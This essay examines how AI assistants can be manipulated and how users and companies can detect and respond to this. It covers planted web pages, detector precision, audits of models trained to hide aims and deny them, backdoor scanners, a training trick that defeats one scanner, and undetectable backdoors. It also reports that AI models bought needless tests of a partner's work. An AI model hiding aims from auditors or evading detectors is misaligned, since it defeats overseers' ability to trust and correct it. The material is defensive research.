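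The fraudster with the planted telephone number has no business to lose and is hard to trace. With P = 0, the formula gives 50/50 = 1, so cheating pays unless exposure is certain. His only real cost is planting the number. If he spends $50 on that and would make $5,000 from callers who check nothing, checks would have to stop 99% of that income to make the fraud unprofitable. Even if every caller made the website check, which catches 80%, he would still take in $1,000.

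Against someone like this, a random check protects only the call it covers. An organisation that checks one support number in ten prevents 8% of its expected loss, and the fraudster carries on. Each check therefore has to be worth its cost under the rule for single answers. It makes more sense to check every number before a payment and none before a question about opening hours than to check a tenth of both. Random checks are still a good way to find out how often numbers are false. They might also hurt the fraudster if each discovery got his pages removed, but the campaigns Globes described publish thousands of posts a day, so losing a few would make little difference to him.

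### How often people check

Ryser and colleagues cite the EY AI Sentiment Index for 2025, which found that fewer than one in three users regularly verified AI-generated content. In Germany, only 27% did. In the KPMG study, two-thirds of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and more than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much.

By contrast, *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and found that most said they checked answers, including 91.5% of those who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers and 80.8% of the rest. Much of the difference from EY's figure is probably due to wording, because this survey asked whether people verified answers at all, while EY's figure is for doing so regularly. People in Kenya and Nigeria may also see more obvious mistakes, because AI models have learned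 less about their countries than about richer ones. Checking may cost them more, since mobile data is expensive, and take more effort, since local reference sources are scarce.

All these figures are self-reported, but an experiment at Pennsylvania State University recorded what people did. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received a false answer, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people used a highly conversational chatbot and others a plainer one. They found the false information more credible when it came from the conversational chatbot.

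The researchers also varied whether people could check the information. One group saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong, another had to click a verification button to continue, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no such option. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who used the button, and the warning icon by itself made no difference.

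People who choose to click may already be more suspicious, so the fall in trust among them doesn't prove that checking caused it. The group that had to click is better evidence because everyone in it clicked. The half who didn't click may not have been careless. They had nothing at stake in the experiment, and under the rule for checking, an answer they would never use isn't worth even a few seconds.

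Making a check quick is still the most direct way to get more people to make it. If the website check cost 10 cents instead of $1, it would be worth making even for a number that nobody had tried to manipulate. A verification button inside a chatbot can expose an ordinary error, and perhaps a planted page if it consults better sources. But the button belongs to the same service as the answer, so an operator who slants the answers can also slant what the button shows.

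## Testing the system and warning its users

A separate program could read every answer and warn users about suspicious ones, so they would not have to decide when to check. A program independent of the operator would usually have only the text of the answer to work with, because operators rarely show anyone their instructions.

### How many alarms are correct

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested how well language models can detect hidden intentions by having several of them judge a collection of answers created for the test. The collection covered ten kinds of hidden intention, including covert advertising, political slant, false claims of expertise, invented consensus and emotional pressure. The list is broader than deliberate manipulation because some kinds, such as vagueness and excessive caution, can arise in training without anyone wanting them. Two small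 models answered 4,000 questions, with instructions that made them express a hidden intention in half of the answers.

In one version of the test, the judge received a description of the intention to look for. In another, it received only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The second version is closer to real conditions, because users aren't told what kind of manipulation to expect. With the general instruction, GPT-4.1 raised false alarms on 19% of the clean answers and missed 20% of the manipulated ones. GPT-5.4, a later model, raised false alarms on 10% but missed 27%.

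Those error rates might be tolerable if half of all answers really were manipulated. Suppose instead that the prevalence is 1%, or 100 answers in 10,000. GPT-4.1 would flag 80 of those 100, along with 1,881 of the 9,900 clean answers. Only 80 of its 1,961 alarms, about 4%, would be correct. That share is the detector's precision. If m is the prevalence, t the share of manipulated answers that the detector flags, and f the share of clean answers that it flags, Bayes' rule gives:

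precision = tm / (tm + f(1 − m))

For GPT-5.4, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.0073 / (0.0073 + 0.099), or about 7%. A detector that catches 80% of manipulated answers could flag no more than about 0.8% of clean ones if at least half of its alarms are to be correct at this prevalence.

| Judge | What it was told to look for | False alarms | Missed | Correct alarms at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
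| GPT-4.1 | The right intention | 10% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Any of the ten | 29% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Manipulation in general | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | The right intention | 11% | 18% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Any of the ten | 21% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Manipulation in general | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| o3 | The right intention | 10% | 22% | 7% |
| o3 | Any of the ten | 13% | 33% | 5% |
| o3 | Manipulation in general | 3% | 52% | 14% |

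*Error rates from Srivastav and colleagues, averaged over the ten intentions. The last column is calculated from them.*

An auditor who doesn't know which intention to expect might give the judge all ten descriptions. This raised the judges' overall scores in the test, where half of the answers were manipulated. But if only 1% of answers were manipulated, it would lower GPT-5.4's precision from 7% to 4%, because it doubles the false alarms. The reasoning model o3 has the best precision of the three judges when it gets only the general instruction, but it misses more than half of the manipulated answers.

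A detector with low precision can still be useful for choosing which answers to check. For the travel site with the secret hotel deal, a $2 check paid for itself only if at least 2.5% of the recommendations checked were slanted. If only 1% were slanted, customers would lose money by checking every recommendation. If GPT-5.4 flagged suspicious recommendations with the error rates above, about 7% of the flagged ones would be slanted, so checking only those would save money. Over 10,000 recommendations, customers would spend $2,126 on 1,063 checks and avoid $5,840 in losses. A regulator would need much stronger evidence than one of these flags to fine the site.

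Real answers are probably harder to judge than those in the test. The test intentions were overt and fitted into a single reply, whereas an operator could slant each reply slightly over a long conversation. The researchers read the reasoning that one judge, QwQ-32B, wrote before its verdicts and found that it often explained manipulative answers away as harmless. In the case of the supplier's telephone number, a judge that reads only the text has no more information than a human reader.

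### Warning people during a conversation

A detector protects people only if they respond to its warnings. In the October 2026 experiment described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people in the United States asked an assistant for advice on a topic they had chosen. The assistant, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. For 238 of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. Labels under its replies identified the kind of pressure it was applying, and users could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the tactic's possible aim.

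Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100. On average, people without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the assistant's aim, while people with warnings moved 3.3 points. The warned group also trusted the assistant's intentions less, rating them 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the unwarned group. Their willingness to act on its advice fell too, though by less than their opinion of its ethics. Only 4.6% of the warned group's messages questioned the assistant's motives, and 40.5% offered no resistance, so the warnings may have worked mainly by getting people to discount what they read.

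These warnings were more accurate than any a real user is likely to get. Before each reply, the assistant wrote a private plan naming any tactic and hidden aim it would use, and the interface took its labels from that plan. A dishonest operator would not share such plans, so an outside warning system would have to infer the tactics from the conversation. The researchers tried this and gave up. On 100 replies, agreement between two human annotators was 0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the annotators and a language model used as a classifier was 0.01 to 0.11.

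The experiment also had no group with an honest assistant, so the harm that false warnings would do is unknown. If 1% of answers were manipulated, a system with GPT-5.4's error rates would put warnings on nearly 14 honest answers for every manipulated one it caught. If people discounted good advice as heavily as they discounted bad advice in this experiment, the warnings would be worthwhile only if a manipulated answer did about 14 times as much harm as an honest one did good. Warnings may also make people more suspicious of AI assistants in general. After the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone, belief that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart had fallen further among people who had seen warnings than among those who hadn't.

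Participants received the notice, the labels and the explanations together, so it is unclear which of them produced the effect. If the opening notice alone was enough, a detector might add little to a standing reminder that the assistant could be manipulative, though people tend to stop noticing reminders that never change. In a preliminary study with 12 people, participants liked the short labels and largely ignored a detailed panel beside the conversation.

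### Auditing a model for hidden aims

An audit looks for a hidden aim in the model itself, and can be done before anyone relies on the answers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted such aims to measure how often audits succeed. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, subtle self-promotion, and giving only praise to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The team also trained the models not to admit what they were doing.

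An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many different opening passages, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. A model trained to keep a secret in conversation may still reveal it in other kinds of writing. For instance, when the agent had models write the user's side of a conversation, the ones that flattered Anthropic's researchers produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on two of these models.

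Tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best text-based ones. One of them, which pushed the model towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models confessed to faults they did not have. How hard a model was to audit also depended heavily on how it was trained. The hardest were models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then explicitly penalised for confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on those models.

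A clean audit is therefore modest evidence that a model has no hidden aim. If an organisation thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. For the hardest models, where the tools found the behaviour in an average of 22% of attempts, the chance falls only to about 8%. Even these figures may be too favourable, because every model in the experiment had something to find and the agent had that information. The experiment could not show how often an investigator would report a hidden aim in a model that has none.

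Earlier results with human investigators were also mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another 2025 study, investigators who could only exchange text with models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Most users of commercial assistants can also only chat with the system. They can't make it continue raw text or look at its internal activity, and the operator's instructions may affect what they see.

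### Scanning for backdoors

Ordinary questioning is especially poor at finding a backdoor, because the behaviour appears only when the input contains the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by Microsoft researchers, that exploits models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples in their training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and has it generate text under 510 different settings. Models with backdoors often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

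The scanner collects the fragments that recur and measures the model's response to each one. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner then tests the ten most likely candidates. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

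The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low rate. A scanner with a false alarm rate of 20% would pass all 13 about one time in 18. If the true rate were 5%, and one downloadable model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 15% of alarms would be correct. False alarms matter less here than for a judge of manipulative answers, because the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger, which someone can type in to see what the model does.

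The method is best suited to triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The test used simpler sampling than Microsoft's scanner does, so it is stronger evidence against the idea behind the first step than against the finished tool. Still, a fraudster could prefer a topic to a phrase, since customers will mention a supplier's name or a medical condition on their own.

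Running a suspect model is risky if the model can do anything besides write text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. All fine-tuning amplifies some tokens, so the method compares each score with the scores from a handful of clean fine-tuned models. When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

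Khilar then defeated the method. An attacker who knows about the score can train the model to keep it low while the backdoor still works perfectly, and the method recovered none of the triggers hidden this way. Published detectors often have this problem because attackers can read how they work, so a good result against attackers who didn't know about the test may not last.

Both scanners need the model's weights, and Khilar's also needs the original model, so they suit a hospital or company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines. The employee can't scan a commercial assistant, and a scan wouldn't find a number planted on a web page.

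### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Better scanners will not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can build some backdoors that no feasible test will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's test cases, but the company can secretly sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

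An attacker can build such a backdoor with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The altered model checks whether part of each application is a valid signature. If it is, the model gives whatever output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

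Someone who can inspect the weights might notice the machinery for checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues designed another backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The altered numbers look random to anyone without the secret. Detecting them would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that no known method can solve fast enough. This proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer.

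"Undetectable" in these results means that no efficient method of detection exists, so a test with unlimited computing power might still work. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a class of deeper networks, honest and backdoored models can be so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. An honestly trained model of this kind also has pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output, but finding such a pair is infeasible. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret pattern first and builds the network's first layer around it. Adding the pattern to any input then gives a very different input with nearly the same output.

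That result requires a frozen, random first layer, whole-number inputs, and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Commercial assistants are not built this way, and making a model confuse two inputs is different from making an assistant recommend a supplier. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe its cryptographic tools as far from practical. None of these papers shows that anyone has put such a backdoor into a commercial assistant.

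In theory, defenders have better prospects against outsiders who can only poison training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can teach a model their rule for recognising a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn the rule this way, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

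Kaneko assumes that the defender has the weights and enough examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. A defender who has never seen it triggered may not have any that do. The proof is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists. Even so, the results together suggest that unfindable backdoors are more a reason to worry about whoever trains the model than about strangers posting text for it to learn from.

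A trainer could try to remove the worry by proving that the training followed a published procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof would not reveal doctored random numbers unless it covered them too. The customer could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. But this works only when the customer specifies the training and rents the computing power. A company that buys a finished assistant gets the provider's own choices of data and method, with no agreed procedure to compare them with, so it has to trust the people who built the system, as Thompson concluded about compilers.

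### What signatures, attestation and published instructions prove

Companies can offer several kinds of technical evidence about the system that produced an answer. All of them can be useful, but people can easily overestimate what they prove.

A developer can sign the fingerprint of a model's weights with a secret key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm who released the file. The user needs to get that public key by an independent route. Like the fingerprint alone, a signature does not show how the developer trained the model. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, called for protection against improper changes from development to deployment, but a signature covers only the time after signing.

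Someone who uses a model over the internet never sees the model file. Attestation addresses this with a chip in the server that measures the software as it loads and signs a report of the result. The user's software compares the report with the expected fingerprint. If they match, and the chip's protections have held, the server has loaded that program and model. The report does not show whether the program is honest, and it covers only what the chip measured, so an operator might attest to the model and still add secret instructions to each question. Mathematical proofs that a computation ran correctly have the same gap. According to *ServeGuard* (2026), most cryptographic proofs about AI models are of this kind.

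Without such hardware, a customer can test which model an interface serves by sending the same questions to the interface and to a trusted copy, then comparing the answers statistically. This matters because a cheaper model, even from the same company, may be easier to manipulate. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a question half of the time, and a cheap substitute does so 30% of the time. If the operator has replaced the model entirely, 100 repetitions will usually reveal it, because chance typically moves the result by only about five percentage points. If the operator uses the substitute for one request in 100, the share of "yes" answers falls only to 49.8%, and detecting that gap takes about 250,000 repetitions. The test also requires a trusted copy, which customers normally can't get if the provider keeps the model private.

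An operator can also publish the instructions it gives the model, as xAI promised to do after the unauthorised change to Grok, so that readers can check them for favoured products or forbidden subjects. But the published text is only the company's statement of those instructions, and an employee who secretly changed the real ones might not update the public copy. The text is stronger evidence when attestation ties it to the running service. Even then, the instructions would not show any slant that comes from the model's training.

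| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed weights** | The file is the one that the key's holder signed | How the developer trained the model, and which file a remote service runs |
| **Attestation** | The server loaded particular software, if the chip is sound | Whether that software is honest, and anything the chip did not measure |
| **Model identity test** | The interface answered the test questions much as the trusted copy did | Rare substitutions, and faults that the trusted copy shares |
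| **Published instructions** | What the operator says it tells the model | Whether the model receives that text and no other |

None of this evidence shows that the retrieved pages are accurate. The employee's assistant could run a correctly signed model on attested hardware, under instructions that anyone can read, and still find the fraudster's page in a search. It would then report the false number while working as designed.

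### When the signatures or the provider are in doubt

Signatures and attestation are only as strong as the cryptography behind them. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both brought forward to the first half of 2027 their own move to newer US standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in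 use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

The announcement doesn't show that anyone can forge a signature on a model. But if a signature method failed, an attacker could sign an altered file in the developer's name, and every routine check would accept it. An organisation that relies on signed models should therefore find out which method its suppliers use and when they will replace it. The newer standards are designed to resist quantum computers. Several rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, which also keeps inspectors from finding the backdoor built from doctored random numbers.

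Even a valid signature does not reassure a customer who distrusts the company that made it. A US federal appeals court ruled on a dispute of this kind on 25 September 2026, voting 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) traces the dispute to the government's refusal to accept any restrictions after Anthropic asked it not to use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

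That argument is about what a provider could do, so the ruling is poor evidence that Anthropic has manipulated anything. Every company that trains and updates a model has the same ability. The law is also unsettled. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

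A customer can run a signed, downloadable model on its own machines so that the provider can't change it from one day to the next. The model will still contain whatever the provider trained into it. If the customer connects it to a search engine, it will also read the same planted pages as any other assistant.

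## Adjusting trust after a manipulation comes to light

Suppose a supplier rings about an unpaid bill, and the employee's company discovers that the money went to a fraudster whose number its assistant had given out. The company should call its bank before doing anything else, because the bank may still be able to stop the payment. It should also save a copy of the answer, its links and any memory notes before deleting anything. It can then work through these steps:

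1. Establish which route the manipulation took and when it began. A link in the answer may lead to a planted page, a memory note may show when the assistant saved it, and an operator can look up when somebody last edited its instructions.
2. List every answer that the manipulation could have touched, including details that staff have since copied into contact lists or payment systems.
3. Recheck the answers that led to action, starting with payments that the bank could still reverse. Use independent checks.
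4. Decide, for each kind of question, when to use the assistant again.

### An example with 400 answers

Suppose the company traces the false number to a forum post that appeared four weeks ago. The assistant has given staff 400 answers since then, all logged. Forty of them concern suppliers' contact or bank details, and 12 of those 40 led to a payment or a changed setting, such as a new account number in the payment system. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, rechecking the 12 takes four hours. The other 28 can wait a day or two, but the company should mark them as unconfirmed at once so that nobody acts on them.

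Searching the log for the false number takes seconds, but it would miss any other numbers the fraudster has planted. The company might also check a random sample of the remaining 360 answers, in case it has identified the wrong route. If it checks 60 and finds no false answers, as many as 16 of the 360 could still be false (at 95% confidence).

The list grows quickly when the company knows less. If it can't identify the route, the manipulation could have affected any subject. If it can't establish the dates, it has to review the whole log, which here covers a year.

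| What the company knows | Answers on the list | Those that led to a payment or changed setting | Time to recheck those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route and dates | 40 | 12 | 4 hours |
| Dates only | 400 | 60 | 20 hours |
| Route only | 520 | 156 | 52 hours |
| Neither | 5,200 | 780 | 260 hours |

*Illustrative figures, assuming 400 answers every four weeks for a year, of which 60 led to a payment or a changed setting.*

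Once the route of the manipulation is known, finding the date it began is worth a day's work because it saves 48 hours of rechecking. Even a rough limit helps. A browser extension, for example, can't have altered anything before it was installed. Sometimes the provider supplies the date, as xAI did when it traced Grok's behaviour to a change made early one morning. A company without a log can start from its bank records and check every new payee and every changed account number.

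The assistant may also have saved a note from the planted page, so removing the page may not be enough. The company can test whether the problem is gone by repeating the original question. If the false number used to appear in one reply out of five and nothing has changed, the chance of 14 clean replies in a row is about 4% (0.8^14). Clean replies would be much weaker evidence that a backdoor is gone. Even after a clean test, the fraudster can publish another page, so a shared list of checked supplier numbers is safer than asking the assistant again.

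### How far distrust should spread

One false number is a reason to distrust other answers only if the same cause could have affected them. In a simple example from Chu and Huang's test of AI models, an agent assigns jobs in several areas of work, and a software change then alters performance in only one. Results from another area provide no evidence about the one that changed.

The company has to decide separately which subjects and which assistants to distrust, because the two depend on the cause in different ways.

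| Likely cause | Subjects to distrust | Assistants to distrust | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | Those the campaign covers | Any that might retrieve it | Several assistants give the same false answer and cite similar pages |
| False memory note | Those the note mentions | One account or shared workspace | The answer changes when memory is off |
| Operator's instructions | Any on which the operator could gain | That operator's service | Another service using the same model answers differently |
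| Training data or weights | Hard to limit | Every service built on the model | The false answer persists in several services with search and memory off |

Suppose the company thinks there is a 70% chance that the number came from a page a second assistant also reads, in which case that assistant would repeat it half the time. If the second assistant doesn't read that page, its risk of giving a planted number stays at 2%. Its overall risk for this question is then about 36% (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.02). The risk for a recipe conversion has hardly changed in either assistant.

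Users who learn that an AI answer gave a false support number for one supplier should also distrust other support numbers in AI answers, because the call centre campaigns described earlier targeted hundreds of brands. To distrust a whole provider, they need evidence of a cause that its products share, such as an employee who got past a review process that covers all of them. Distrusting every assistant on every subject would require a cause common to all assistants, and a forum post about one supplier is not such a cause.

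In the experiment described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants trusted AI in general less after learning that one assistant had secretly steered them. Part of that drop may be reasonable, since they had also learned that such steering is possible and hard to notice. But the researchers had written that assistant's instructions themselves, so its behavior wasn't evidence of what commercial assistants do.

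### How trust falls and recovers

Most research on repairing trust is about people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), 200 students on business courses played managers hiring a tax accountant and watched a filmed job interview. The recruiter told the candidate that people at her last employer had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. In some versions they said she hadn't known the tax rules, and in others that she had done it deliberately. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

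An apology generally restored more trust than a denial when someone was accused of incompetence, but a denial restored more when the accusation was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues argue that people know competent people sometimes perform badly, so they don't conclude much from one failure and can believe a promise to improve. But people assume that only a dishonest person cheats, so confessing to it even once does lasting damage.

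In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found the candidate guilty. The same pattern held, although she generally lost trust if the ruling showed that her response had been untrue. But when she was guilty of deliberate cheating, students rated her almost as highly on most measures if she had lied about it as if she had confessed. Neither response fully restored trust. Ratings were higher than those a separate group gave just after hearing the accusation, but generally lower than those the same group gave before hearing it.

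According to *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), saying nothing is a poor choice in both cases because it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement. The advice for companies is less settled. Fuoli and colleagues note that crisis communication specialists have generally considered an apology best for a company's image, whereas the experiments on individuals favour denial after an accusation of dishonesty.

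These findings give companies a reason to describe manipulation as error. A travel site caught favouring one hotel chain would rather apologise for a faulty ranking system than admit to a secret deal. The accountant's tax return was the same in every version of the interview, and only the explanation for it differed. Users should therefore give little weight to how sorry a company sounds, and more to whether it explains how and when the system was manipulated and identifies a repair that others can check.

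Experiments with machines also show that an explanation can restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people trusted a robot much less after it broke their trust. By the end, average trust had nearly returned to its earlier level among those who received an explanation from the robot, at 7.89, compared with 6.21 among the rest. This doesn't show that explaining made the robot more reliable. A language model can produce a convincing explanation for almost anything, including a false number.

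Experience can also change people's trust if they find out which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues found that students relied heavily on an AI adviser from the start and became more cautious only after seeing evidence of its mistakes. In their last experiment, AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. Fan and colleagues found higher trust after runs of correct explanations, though the same pattern would appear if people trusted nearly everything. A company that discovers a manipulation should therefore tell its staff exactly which answers were false, because a general warning gives them nothing to learn from.

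Telling people about a manipulation afterwards may not undo its influence. In the DISARM experiment, even after learning the assistant's hidden aim, participants who had seen no warnings still rated its advice more highly than those who had seen warnings. The company should recheck decisions that relied on the assistant's advice rather than assume that staff will discount what they have read.

### Where this research may not apply

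All these studies measured whether people trusted a system again, not whether they should have. After an ordinary machine fault, the answers to those two questions are fairly close. If engineers repair a failed autopilot and it then flies well for a year, that year is evidence that the repair worked. A year of good answers from an AI assistant is much weaker evidence if a fraudster wanted to change only one answer, because the others would have been good anyway.

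The research on people also assumes that the party who apologises is the one who did wrong. With a planted page, the wrongdoer is a stranger who will never apologise, while the provider failed to stop him. People take one dishonest act as a sign of stable character, which an assistant does not have. The provider can replace its model or instructions overnight, so an assistant that misled someone may be a different system days later. This could justify forgiving it faster than a dishonest accountant, but a system with a good record could equally have changed for the worse.

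Kim and colleagues studied first impressions of a stranger in a classroom exercise, with no real money at stake. They mention earlier work in which denial did better than admission after longer interactions. An employee who has used the same assistant every day for two years may react differently from a student watching an interview.

### The cost of too much distrust

A company that has lost money to a fraudster may do better to stop using the assistant only for the affected subject than to ban it altogether. Suppose each answer saves $4 of staff time. Every four weeks, the 360 answers on unaffected subjects save $1,440 and lose about $90 to ordinary errors, at the earlier illustrative rate of 25 cents each, so banning them would cost the company about $1,350. The 40 answers about suppliers save $160, but at a 2% risk of manipulation their expected loss is about $370, so the company would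 gain about $210 by stopping only those.

Overprotection is also common among AI models deciding how far to trust a partner. In 32 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, the best choice was to skip a test of the partner's work. Six of the seven models often bought one anyway, and 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. People may behave differently, but a company that has just been defrauded could easily waste money on checks in the same way.

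Widespread distrust can also harm honest services. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) describes a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling. This lowers the average quality, and buyers offer even less. In the worst case, trade stops even though buyers would pay for a good car if they could recognise one.

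Suppose an honest assistant is worth $30 a month to its user and costs $22 to run. A secretly slanted one is worth $10 and costs $5 to run after hidden payments from advertisers. If users believe that 70% of services are honest but can't tell which, they will pay up to $24 (0.7 × $30 + 0.3 × $10), and the honest services survive. If a scandal lowers that belief to 50%, users will pay only $20, and the honest services close even though they are as honest as before.

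Akerlof thought that guarantees, brand names and licences could counteract this. An assistant's provider could promise to refund losses from planted numbers. At the earlier illustrative costs, refunds would cost the provider 45 cents per answer if 0.1% of answers were manipulated and $9 if 2% were, so a careless provider could not afford to make the same promise. The argument fits hidden incentives better than planted pages, because an operator knows about its own secret deals, but an honest provider may not know its answers have been manipulated. Many assistants are also free, so distrust may reduce their use without affecting their price.

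A rule that nobody pays a new account without ringing a known number does more good than suspecting every answer. It protects the company whether the false details came from an assistant, an email or a colleague, and nobody has to decide how much to distrust AI. Users can't see which answers someone has altered, and a single planted one may be very expensive, so some general suspicion is reasonable. But it is hard to justify for the 360 answers on other subjects, and suspecting all 400 equally doesn't help staff choose which ones to check.

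### Stated trust and actual use

Surveys from 2026 show widespread use of AI but low trust in it. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 51% of Americans said they used AI for research, but only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time (AI Directory, 2026). Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 American adults in May for *The AI Trust Report* (2026), and 63% trusted AI only a little or not at all, according to the website mythos.one. Reported chatbot use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

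The Pew Research Center found the same level of use in February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 5,119 American adults, 49% used chatbots and 42% used them to search for information. Among those who didn't use chatbots, 45% gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason. But 60% of all adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, which a person may do without choosing to use AI.

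In a Reuters Institute survey of nine countries, 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, 2026). *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) put weekly use for news alone at 10% worldwide. Only 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, though 44% of chatbot users did, compared with 17% of everyone else.

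More than half of chatbot users did not say they trusted the news they could get from chatbots. People can still use a source they distrust for things that don't matter, or check what it tells them. By their own account, 9% of people in 27 markets used chatbots for news and 4% always or often clicked through to the original source, which suggests that a little under half of users click through regularly. A third of users said they asked chatbots to judge whether a news source was reliable, which is a poor check if someone has manipulated the chatbot.

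None of these results separates manipulation from error. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, but either manipulation or error can make an answer inaccurate. Pew has held back some of its February questions, so it may have asked more on this subject.

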